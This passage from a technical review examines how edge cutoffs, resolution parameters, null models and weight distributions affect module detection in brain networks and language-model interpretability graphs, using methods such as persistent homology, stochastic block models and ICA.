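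Jeub and colleagues varied the resolution parameter γ rather than the cutoff. Evenly spaced values of γ often produce many partitions in which nearly every node is alone, so they proposed choosing the values by event sampling. At any given γ, some pairs of nodes have an edge weaker than γ times its expected weight, which counts against putting them in the same module. Event sampling calculates these pairs' share of the total difference between actual and expected weights, and chooses values of γ that raise this share in equal steps from the point where the network first splits to the point where every node is alone.

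In the eight-node graph, even spacing over the whole range of γ gives the halves 43% of the partitions and the pairs 57%. Event sampling gives the halves 75% and the pairs 25%. At τ = 0.5, the consensus would therefore be the pairs with even spacing and the halves with event sampling.

Event sampling gives a reason for the spacing, but other reasonable rules could give different shares. In tests on networks with two planted levels, it was slightly more accurate than values evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and it still found meaningful structure when 60% of the edges were random. Applying the significance test to partitions from different cutoffs would need a separate check, because the null model treats partitions as independent. An accidental strong edge stays in the graph at every cutoff below its weight and could keep the same two nodes together each time.

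Researchers can also use the shares to assess individual nodes. Özalay and colleagues counted how often each region of the mouse brain was assigned to its consensus module. Three of the six modules were clearly more consistent than the rest. The separation between modules declined with age when the team used only those three (p = 0.026), but not when they used all six (p = 0.88). Unstable modules can therefore hide a change in the stable ones, although choosing modules after looking at the data makes a chance finding more likely.

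### Following components through every cutoff

Persistent homology tracks features of a graph, such as connected components and loops, as the cutoff moves through every value, so it needs no grid of cutoffs. To track components, the method starts with no edges, adds them from strongest to weakest, and records the weight of each edge that joins two separate components. A graph of N nodes that ends up connected has N − 1 such edges.

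The eight-node graph has seven merges. Four occur at 0.9, when the pairs form, two at 0.5, when the pairs join into halves, and one at 0.2, when the halves join. Other cutoffs give no new information, because the graph changes only at these three weights. *Persistent Homology in Sparse Regression and its Application to Brain Morphometry* (2014) proves that a graph with q different edge weights has at most q + 1 versions, and that the full sequence of versions is unique. *Reviews* (2021), a survey of topological methods for brain networks, therefore calls the approach "threshold-free".

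*Topological Brain Network Distances* (2018) shows that as edges are removed, the number of components can only rise and the number of independent loops can only fall. Curves of these counts are therefore easier to compare than curves of path length, which can rise and then fall. But the number of loops equals the number of edges minus the number of nodes plus the number of components, so at equal densities it gives no information beyond the number of components.

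The 2014 paper notes that the procedure, when applied to components, is equivalent to single-linkage clustering, so it is also prone to chaining. Including every cutoff doesn't prevent this, because a single edge is enough to merge two components at any cutoff.

Researchers often treat a feature that lasts over a long range of cutoffs as more important than one that soon disappears. But which range is longer can depend on whether length is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the eight-node graph, the pairs last from 0.9 to 0.5, a difference of 0.4, and the halves from 0.5 to 0.2, a difference of 0.3. As ratios, these ranges are 1.8 and 2.5. The scale doesn't affect the order of the mergers, but it does affect which partition lasts longest, and choosing how to space the cutoffs means choosing a scale.

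### Persistent homology in language models

Several recent studies apply persistent homology to language models, usually to the tokens of a text rather than the parts of the model. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) tracks components and loops among the model's internal representations of tokens. *Augmenting Bias Detection in LLMs Using Topological Data Analysis* (2025) uses a sequence of graphs like the one above to help detect bias. *HalluZig* (2026), a method for detecting false statements by language models, links tokens according to the attention between them. It keeps only the edges in a top percentile before the topological analysis, so its results can still depend on a cutoff.

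AlMarri (2026), in *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, used the attention patterns of BERT, an older language model, to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, and compared the approach with a simpler one. For each sentence, AlMarri drew one graph of the tokens for each of the model's 144 attention heads, found the values at which components merged, and summarised them in ten numbers per head. A classifier trained on these numbers scored 0.438 on sentences from unfamiliar sources, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A classifier trained on four simple attention statistics per head, such as how evenly attention is spread, scored 0.508. The difference was barely compatible with chance (95% interval −0.140 to 0.001), so the study gives no reason to prefer the topological summary.

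AlMarri also proved that this summary loses information. Averaging the attention in both directions hides some differences in which token attends to which, and the list of merger values does not record which tokens joined. Two graphs with entirely different groups can therefore have the same summary. Someone searching for modules would have to keep the whole tree of mergers, and would again have to choose where to cut it to get a single partition.

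## Finding modules without a cutoff

The most direct way to avoid choosing a cutoff is to keep every edge and search the full weighted graph for the partition with the highest modularity score, Q. The formula for Q works unchanged if all weights are positive, but negative edges need a separate rule.

### Negative edges

The ordinary Q was designed for positive weights, but correlations can be negative. In *The Importance of Being Negative*, Zhan, Jenkins and colleagues (2016) write that existing methods for finding brain modules either ignore negative edges or weight them arbitrarily. Ignoring them amounts to a cutoff at zero. Li and colleagues ignored negative edges in their graph of GPT-2's attention heads, although they used no density cutoff.

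Rubinov and Sporns (2011), in *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks*, score the two kinds of edges separately. Q⁺ is the ordinary score for the positive edges. Q⁻ is high when fewer negative edges lie inside modules than expected by chance. The combined score is

Q* = Q⁺ + (v⁻ / (v⁺ + v⁻)) × Q⁻

where v⁺ and v⁻ are the total positive and negative weights. Simply adding Q⁺ and Q⁻ would let a single negative edge between two modules contribute 0.5, however many positive edges the graph had.

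If the sixteen edges between the halves of the eight-node graph weighed −0.2 instead of 0.2, dropping them would give the halves a Q of 0.5. Q* would be 0.65, because it counts the negative edges as further evidence for the division. Taking absolute values would restore the original graph, where the halves have a Q of only 0.20.

Rubinov and Sporns give negative edges less influence because a positive correlation directly places two brain regions in the same module, while a negative one only separates them. This reasoning may not apply to language models. If the nodes are directions in a model's activity, such as principal components, reversing a direction changes nothing in the model but flips the sign of all that node's correlations with other nodes. Q* could then move the node to a different module, so absolute values make more sense for such nodes.

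### The resolution limit and near-equal partitions

Keeping every edge doesn't remove the resolution limit, which Fortunato and Barthélemy described in 2007. In a weighted graph, the limit depends on the total weight, W, instead of the number of edges. At γ = 1, merging modules A and B raises Q if the weight between them exceeds s_A × s_B / 2W, where s_A and s_B are their total strengths.

For example, if an identical copy of the eight-node graph is placed beside the original without connecting them, the weight between the two halves of each copy is still 3.2, but the expected weight falls from 5.4 to 2.7, so the halves merge. The best partition is the two whole copies, with a Q of 0.50, compared with 0.45 for the four halves. Doubling the graph has the same effect as halving γ. Adding more layers of a model to a graph can therefore cause small modules to merge even if their own edges have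 not changed.

Another problem is that very different partitions can have almost the same Q. Rubinov and Sporns cite a 2010 analysis by Good and colleagues, who found that this is likely in modular networks. To look for such partitions, Rubinov and Sporns ran Louvain 1,000 times on each network, refined the results, and made random changes to produce a million candidates. They kept every partition within 1% of the highest Q. In a test network with four clear modules, they found almost no alternatives. As they randomised the network, the number of alternatives peaked around the point where the modules broke down, and the partitions became less alike.

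When every correlation in the ring of 100 signals keeps its full weight, dividing the ring into four arcs of 25 gives a Q of 0.382. The boundaries can go in 25 different positions with exactly the same score, and a division into three arcs scores 0.380. The full weighted graph therefore produces modules with arbitrary boundaries, just as the cut graphs did. Rubinov and Sporns tested their search on a similar lattice. When they averaged all the near-best partitions, the result was as uniform as the lattice itself, with no fixed boundaries. Reporting this average, much as in consensus clustering, would show that the boundaries are arbitrary, which a single partition hides. The 1% margin is itself a threshold, but it applies to partitions and doesn't remove any edges.

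### What the null model expects

The expected term in Q is calculated as if any two nodes could share an edge, but in many graphs of neural networks, edges join only neighbouring layers. Suppose a network has four layers of equal size, and every node has an edge of weight 1 to every node in the next layer. This network has no modules beyond its layers. But if we put the first two layers in one module and the last two in another, two-thirds of the weight lies inside the modules, while the expected share under the null model is half, so Q is 0.17. If the network has twelve such layers, dividing them into three blocks of four consecutive layers gives a Q of 0.48.

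The graphs of Bushnaq and colleagues have this shape, so part of any Q measured on them could come from the order of the layers. The problem is much smaller for attention heads, which can send information to any later layer. In Wang's graph of GPT-2, only heads in the same layer can't be connected, and they make up 8% of all pairs. If all the possible edges had equal weight, no partition of that graph would have a Q above zero.

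One remedy is to calculate the expected weights separately for each pair of connected layers. Another is to compare the network's Q with the Q of copies whose weights have been shuffled within each layer, as Filan and colleagues did with the n-cut.

Correlations need a different null model. If each signal's correlation of 1 with itself is included, the usual expected term, s_i s_j / 2W, equals the product of the two signals' correlations with the sum of all signals. It therefore accounts for a common signal, but not for chance correlations in a limited sample. In 2015, MacMahon and Garlaschelli proposed a null model that accounts for these chance correlations using a result from random matrix theory. The correlation matrix of N unrelated signals, each measured T times, should have no eigenvalue much above (1 + √(N/T))². For 100 neurons measured on 400 tokens, that limit is 2.25. Only the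 parts of the matrix with larger eigenvalues are evidence of real structure.

### Stochastic block models

A stochastic block model describes how a set of groups could have produced the whole graph. The researcher then looks for the groups that account for it best. In the weighted version by Aicher, Jacobs and Clauset (2014), in *Learning Latent Block Structure in Weighted Networks*, a graph arises in three steps:

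1. Each node joins a group.
2. Each pair of groups, and each group with itself, gets a probability that an edge exists and a distribution for the edge's weight, such as a normal distribution with a certain mean and variance.
3. Each pair of nodes gets an edge or no edge, and a weight if there is one, drawn at random according to the two nodes' groups.

Aicher and colleagues give an example with four groups in which no cutoff reveals more than three. The groups are labelled 1 to 4, and each edge's weight is the smaller of its two nodes' labels, plus a little noise. A cutoff of 2.5 leaves groups 1 and 2 without edges and joins groups 3 and 4 completely, so it reveals only two kinds of node. A cutoff of 2 keeps about half the edges with weights near 2, which separates group 2 from the others but still leaves groups 3 and 4 together. The weights distinguish all four groups, and a model of the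 weights can use these differences.

A block model groups nodes that have similar connections to the rest of the graph, whether or not they are strongly connected to each other. In this example, group 1 is not a module because its nodes are connected as weakly to each other as they are to the other nodes.

Grouping nodes by edge weights can also give different groups than grouping them by edges alone. Aicher and colleagues built a graph of the 32 NFL teams, with an edge between teams that played each other in 2009 and the average score difference as its weight. When they used only the edges, the four groups followed the league's divisions and conferences, which determine the schedule. When they used only the weights, the groups followed the teams' skill. A setting, α, controls the balance between edges and weights. They usually set it to one half and left how to choose it for later work.

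### Choosing the number of groups

More groups always allow a closer fit, so a researcher needs a reason to stop adding them. Peixoto (2017), in *Nonparametric weighted stochastic block models*, looks for the partition b with the highest probability given the edges A and the weights x:

P(b | A, x) ∝ P(A | b) × P(x | A, b) × P(b)

This is equivalent to finding the shortest description of the graph. *Urban Boundary Delineation from Commuting Data with Bayesian Stochastic Blockmodeling* (2024) explains that the description length is the number of bits needed to describe the groups plus the number needed to describe the network once the groups are known. An extra group is worthwhile only if it saves more bits in describing the network than it adds in describing the groups.

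The table gives description lengths in bits for the eight-node graph, pruned at each earlier cutoff and binarised. The lengths come from a simple code for the number of groups, their sizes and members, and then the edges between and within groups.

| Cutoff | One group | Two halves | Four pairs | Highest Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 21.6 | 37.4 | One module |
| 0.3 | 32.7 | 21.6 | 37.4 | Two halves |
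| 0.7 | 22.2 | 29.5 | 37.4 | Four pairs |

At a cutoff of 0.7, the pairs have a Q of 0.75, the highest of any partition in the first section, but the shortest description has only one group. Four separate edges among eight nodes are too little evidence for four groups. Fitting the block model can therefore yield no modules, which a search for the highest Q almost never does. The result still depends on the cutoff, since this method finds the halves at 0.3 but no modules at 0.1 or 0.7.

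Peixoto fitted a model to voting records from 475 members of Brazil's lower house, using the correlations between all pairs of members without a cutoff. The model found many groups, which combined into two large ones that matched the government and the opposition. After Peixoto shuffled the correlations among the pairs, the best fit was a single group.

Block models are also less limited by resolution. According to Peixoto, maximising Q can find at most √(2E) communities in a network with N nodes and E edges, while the number this block model can find grows in proportion to N / log N. For a million nodes with ten edges each, the limit for maximising Q is about 3,200 communities.

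Researchers have to check separately whether the groups are strongly connected inside before calling them modules. Peixoto did this for a network of nerve fibres between 1,006 brain regions. The model first separated the two hemispheres and then divided them into groups that largely followed known anatomy. The smallest groups had a Q of only 0.13, and some had fewer internal connections than expected by chance. Q was higher for the larger groups further up the hierarchy. The network therefore had real groups, but many of the smallest were barely modules.

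### When the weight distribution is wrong

A block model replaces the cutoff with an assumption about how the weights vary, and a poor assumption can hide modules. In the uncut eight-node graph, edges inside the halves have an average weight of 0.63, and edges between them have a weight of 0.2. If we model the weights with exponential distributions, dividing the nodes into halves improves the fit by at most 6.6 bits, but describing the halves takes 8.9 bits more than describing one group, so the model finds no modules. Exponential distributions are so broad that a weight of 0.2 would not be unusual even inside a half.

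With normal distributions and noise on the weights with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same division improves the fit by about 42 bits, which easily justifies the division into halves and the extra parameters. The edges are the same in both cases, so whether the graph has modules depends only on the assumed distribution.

Researchers can also compare distributions by description length. For the brain network, Peixoto found that a log-normal distribution described the fibre data better than an exponential one, by a factor of about e⁴⁴⁵⁸ in probability. This comparison only identifies the better of the distributions tried. Peixoto did not report how much the groups found with the two distributions differed.

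A method can also make the opposite error and find groups that are not modules. This is a particular risk when some nodes interact strongly with everything, as in the data of Cantwell and colleagues. Many block models correct for nodes that have more edges than others, but in a complete weighted graph all nodes have the same number of edges and differ only in strength. Aicher and colleagues left a correction for strength to future work. Without one, the model would probably put the strongest nodes in one group and the weakest in another.

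These models also assume that edge weights are independent of one another once the groups are known. Correlations break this assumption, since two nodes that both correlate strongly with a third must also correlate with each other. A block model might therefore divide the ring of signals into arcs as well, because it can account for the strong correlations between neighbours only by grouping those neighbours together. The statistical guarantee against false groups holds for graphs that are random in the way the model assumes.

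### The cost on large graphs

Peixoto's algorithm works in sweeps, each of which tries to move every node once. A sweep takes time proportional to the number of edges, regardless of the number of groups. The algorithm of Aicher and colleagues takes time proportional to the number of edges multiplied by the square of the number of groups, so it becomes slow when a graph has hundreds of small modules.

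Either method should be feasible on the complete graph of a model's attention heads if the number of groups is moderate. But a complete graph of a million SAE features would have 500 billion edges. Storing their weights at four bytes each would take 2 terabytes, and fitting would take many sweeps through all of them. A researcher could fit the block model to a sparser graph with, say, 100 edges per feature, or 50 million in total. They would first have to choose which edges to keep, though, so the largest graphs would still need a cutoff.

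### When discarding weights helps

The methods so far assume that edge weights contain useful information about the modules. Radicchi, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Detectability threshold in weighted modular networks*, show that they can do harm. They analysed networks with two equally large planted modules, using a method that finds the best division from the main eigenvector of the matrix behind Q. If a node has K edges on average, k_in inside its module and k_out outside, and the weights are unrelated to the modules, the method can detect them only if

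k_in − k_out > √K × √(⟨w²⟩ / ⟨w⟩²)

where ⟨w⟩ is the average weight and ⟨w²⟩ the average squared weight. If all weights are equal, the last factor is 1. For exponential weights it is √2.

With 128 edges per node, modules become detectable when 54.4% of the edges fall inside them if the weights are equal, and when 56.3% do if the weights are exponential. If 55% fall inside and the weights are exponential, a researcher can find the modules only by ignoring the weights. When a few edges are so heavy that the standard deviation of the weights is three times their mean, 64% of the edges have to fall inside. Radicchi and colleagues suggest that taking logarithms or ranks of the weights might reduce the problem, but did not test this. In simulations with the Leiden algorithm, modules were also harder to find with exponential weights than with equal ones, both with two modules and with sixteen.

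This is a good argument for ignoring weights that are unrelated to the modules. It doesn't justify applying a cutoff to those weights, because that would amount to deleting edges at random.

The more relevant case for a cutoff is a network where edges are equally common everywhere and only their weights differ. With exponential weights and 128 edges per node, the average weight inside the modules has to be at least 12.4% above the overall average, according to a formula by Radicchi and colleagues. If we keep only edges heavier than twice the average, about 14% of them, and binarise, their formula for unweighted graphs gives a minimum difference of 12.0%. The cutoff does slightly better than the full weights because it limits the influence of the heaviest edges.

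In a complete graph, which most interaction graphs resemble more closely, using all the weights works better than applying a cutoff. A similar calculation for 1,024 nodes, assuming two equal modules and exponential weights, gives a minimum difference of 3.1% with all the weights, 3.9% with the best cutoff, which keeps about 20% of the edges, and 6.8% with a cutoff that keeps 1%. Under these assumptions, a moderate cutoff loses little, but a strict one can hide modules that the full graph would reveal. The best cutoff depends on these assumptions, so 20% is not a general recommendation.

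Radicchi and colleagues believe that their limits apply to every method of community detection, but that can't be true when the weights are unrelated to the modules, because ignoring the weights then lowers the limit. A block model could fit the same weight distribution everywhere and find the modules from the edges alone, so uninformative weights should harm it less than they harm a search for the highest Q.

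They also argue that graphs made from correlations approach the easy case of equal weights as the sample grows, because the error in each correlation shrinks. This is encouraging for language models, because researchers can give them almost unlimited text. However, the argument depends on all pairs inside modules having the same true correlation. If these correlations differ, more text will not make the weights equal.

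### Components instead of edges

Some methods avoid the question of edges by never building a graph of pairs. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied independent component analysis, a standard tool in fMRI research, to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. They recorded the outputs of the models' MLP layers over a text and treated each output as a "neuron". The analysis describes all these series as mixtures of a few sources that are as statistically independent as possible:

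X = AS

X contains the recorded series, S contains the sources, and A contains the amount each source contributes to each neuron. The neurons to which a source contributes strongly form what the team calls a functional network. A neuron can belong to several networks, which is more realistic than a partition if neurons have more than one role.

But every source contributes at least a little to almost every neuron, so Liu and colleagues had to apply a threshold to A to decide which neurons belong to each network. They do not state its value. This threshold sets the size of every network and may affect whether two networks count as the same. They treated networks as similar if their Jaccard index exceeded 0.2, which two networks of 30 neurons each do if they share at least 11. They chose 0.2 because networks with that much overlap looked reasonably similar to them.

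They extracted ten template networks from 100 texts of each type and looked for them in new texts. They found 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and only 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few. The number of components, like γ, therefore affects what counts as a module.

Some of the networks clearly affect GPT-2's performance. On a news classification task, its accuracy fell from 86% to 57% when the team switched off one network of 36 neurons, and to 56% when they switched off all ten networks, which together contain less than 2% of the neurons. Switching off a random 15% of neurons barely changed accuracy, but neither did switching off another of the networks, which has 37 neurons. The random neurons were not matched for the size of their outputs, so the important networks might simply contain the neurons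 with the largest outputs. Switching off equally active neurons from outside each network would test this.

### Sorting neurons and texts together

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, avoid thresholds on both edges and membership. They start with a table of how active each neuron is on each text, and sort the neurons and the texts into K modules at the same time. Each module should contain neurons that are especially active on its own texts. The algorithm moves one neuron at a time to the module that most improves a score, then does the same with the texts, and repeats until nothing moves. The score is the average activity inside modules multiplied by a balance score:

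B = K / Σ (1 / (|S_k| × |U_k|))

where |S_k| is the number of texts in module k and |U_k| the number of neurons. Without this factor, the search tended to produce one huge module and many tiny ones.

The method has no cutoff, but the balance score, B, strongly influences where the boundaries fall. Suppose 1,000 neurons and 100 texts form two modules. If the modules are equally large, B is 25,000. If one has 10% of the neurons and texts and the other has 90%, B is about 1,975, and the average activity inside the modules would have to be nearly 13 times as high to make up the difference. A small, specialised group like the six neurons behind "an" could therefore hardly appear as a module of its own. The method also assigns every neuron to exactly one module, even if the neuron is equally active on all texts.

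The researcher also has to choose K, the number of modules. Yu and colleagues used 5, 10, 15 and 20, and the score can't be used to choose among them. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 64.6 with five modules to 9.0 with twenty, because B shrinks roughly with the square of K. In the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, one of the ten modules covered programming in general, while with twenty, separate modules covered debugging and software systems. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of functions, but a method that must return twenty groups will often divide larger topics whether or not the model itself separates them.

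Their modules scored higher than those of five standard clustering methods, as expected, since only their algorithm was designed to maximise this score. A fairer test used each module's average activity to predict which of seven categories a text belonged to. With ten modules in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 75%, compared with 73% for the best other method. The main text reports no ablations and no control with shuffled activity or random groups of neurons. Averages over random groups might also predict the category fairly well, since they too summarise the activity of thousands of neurons.
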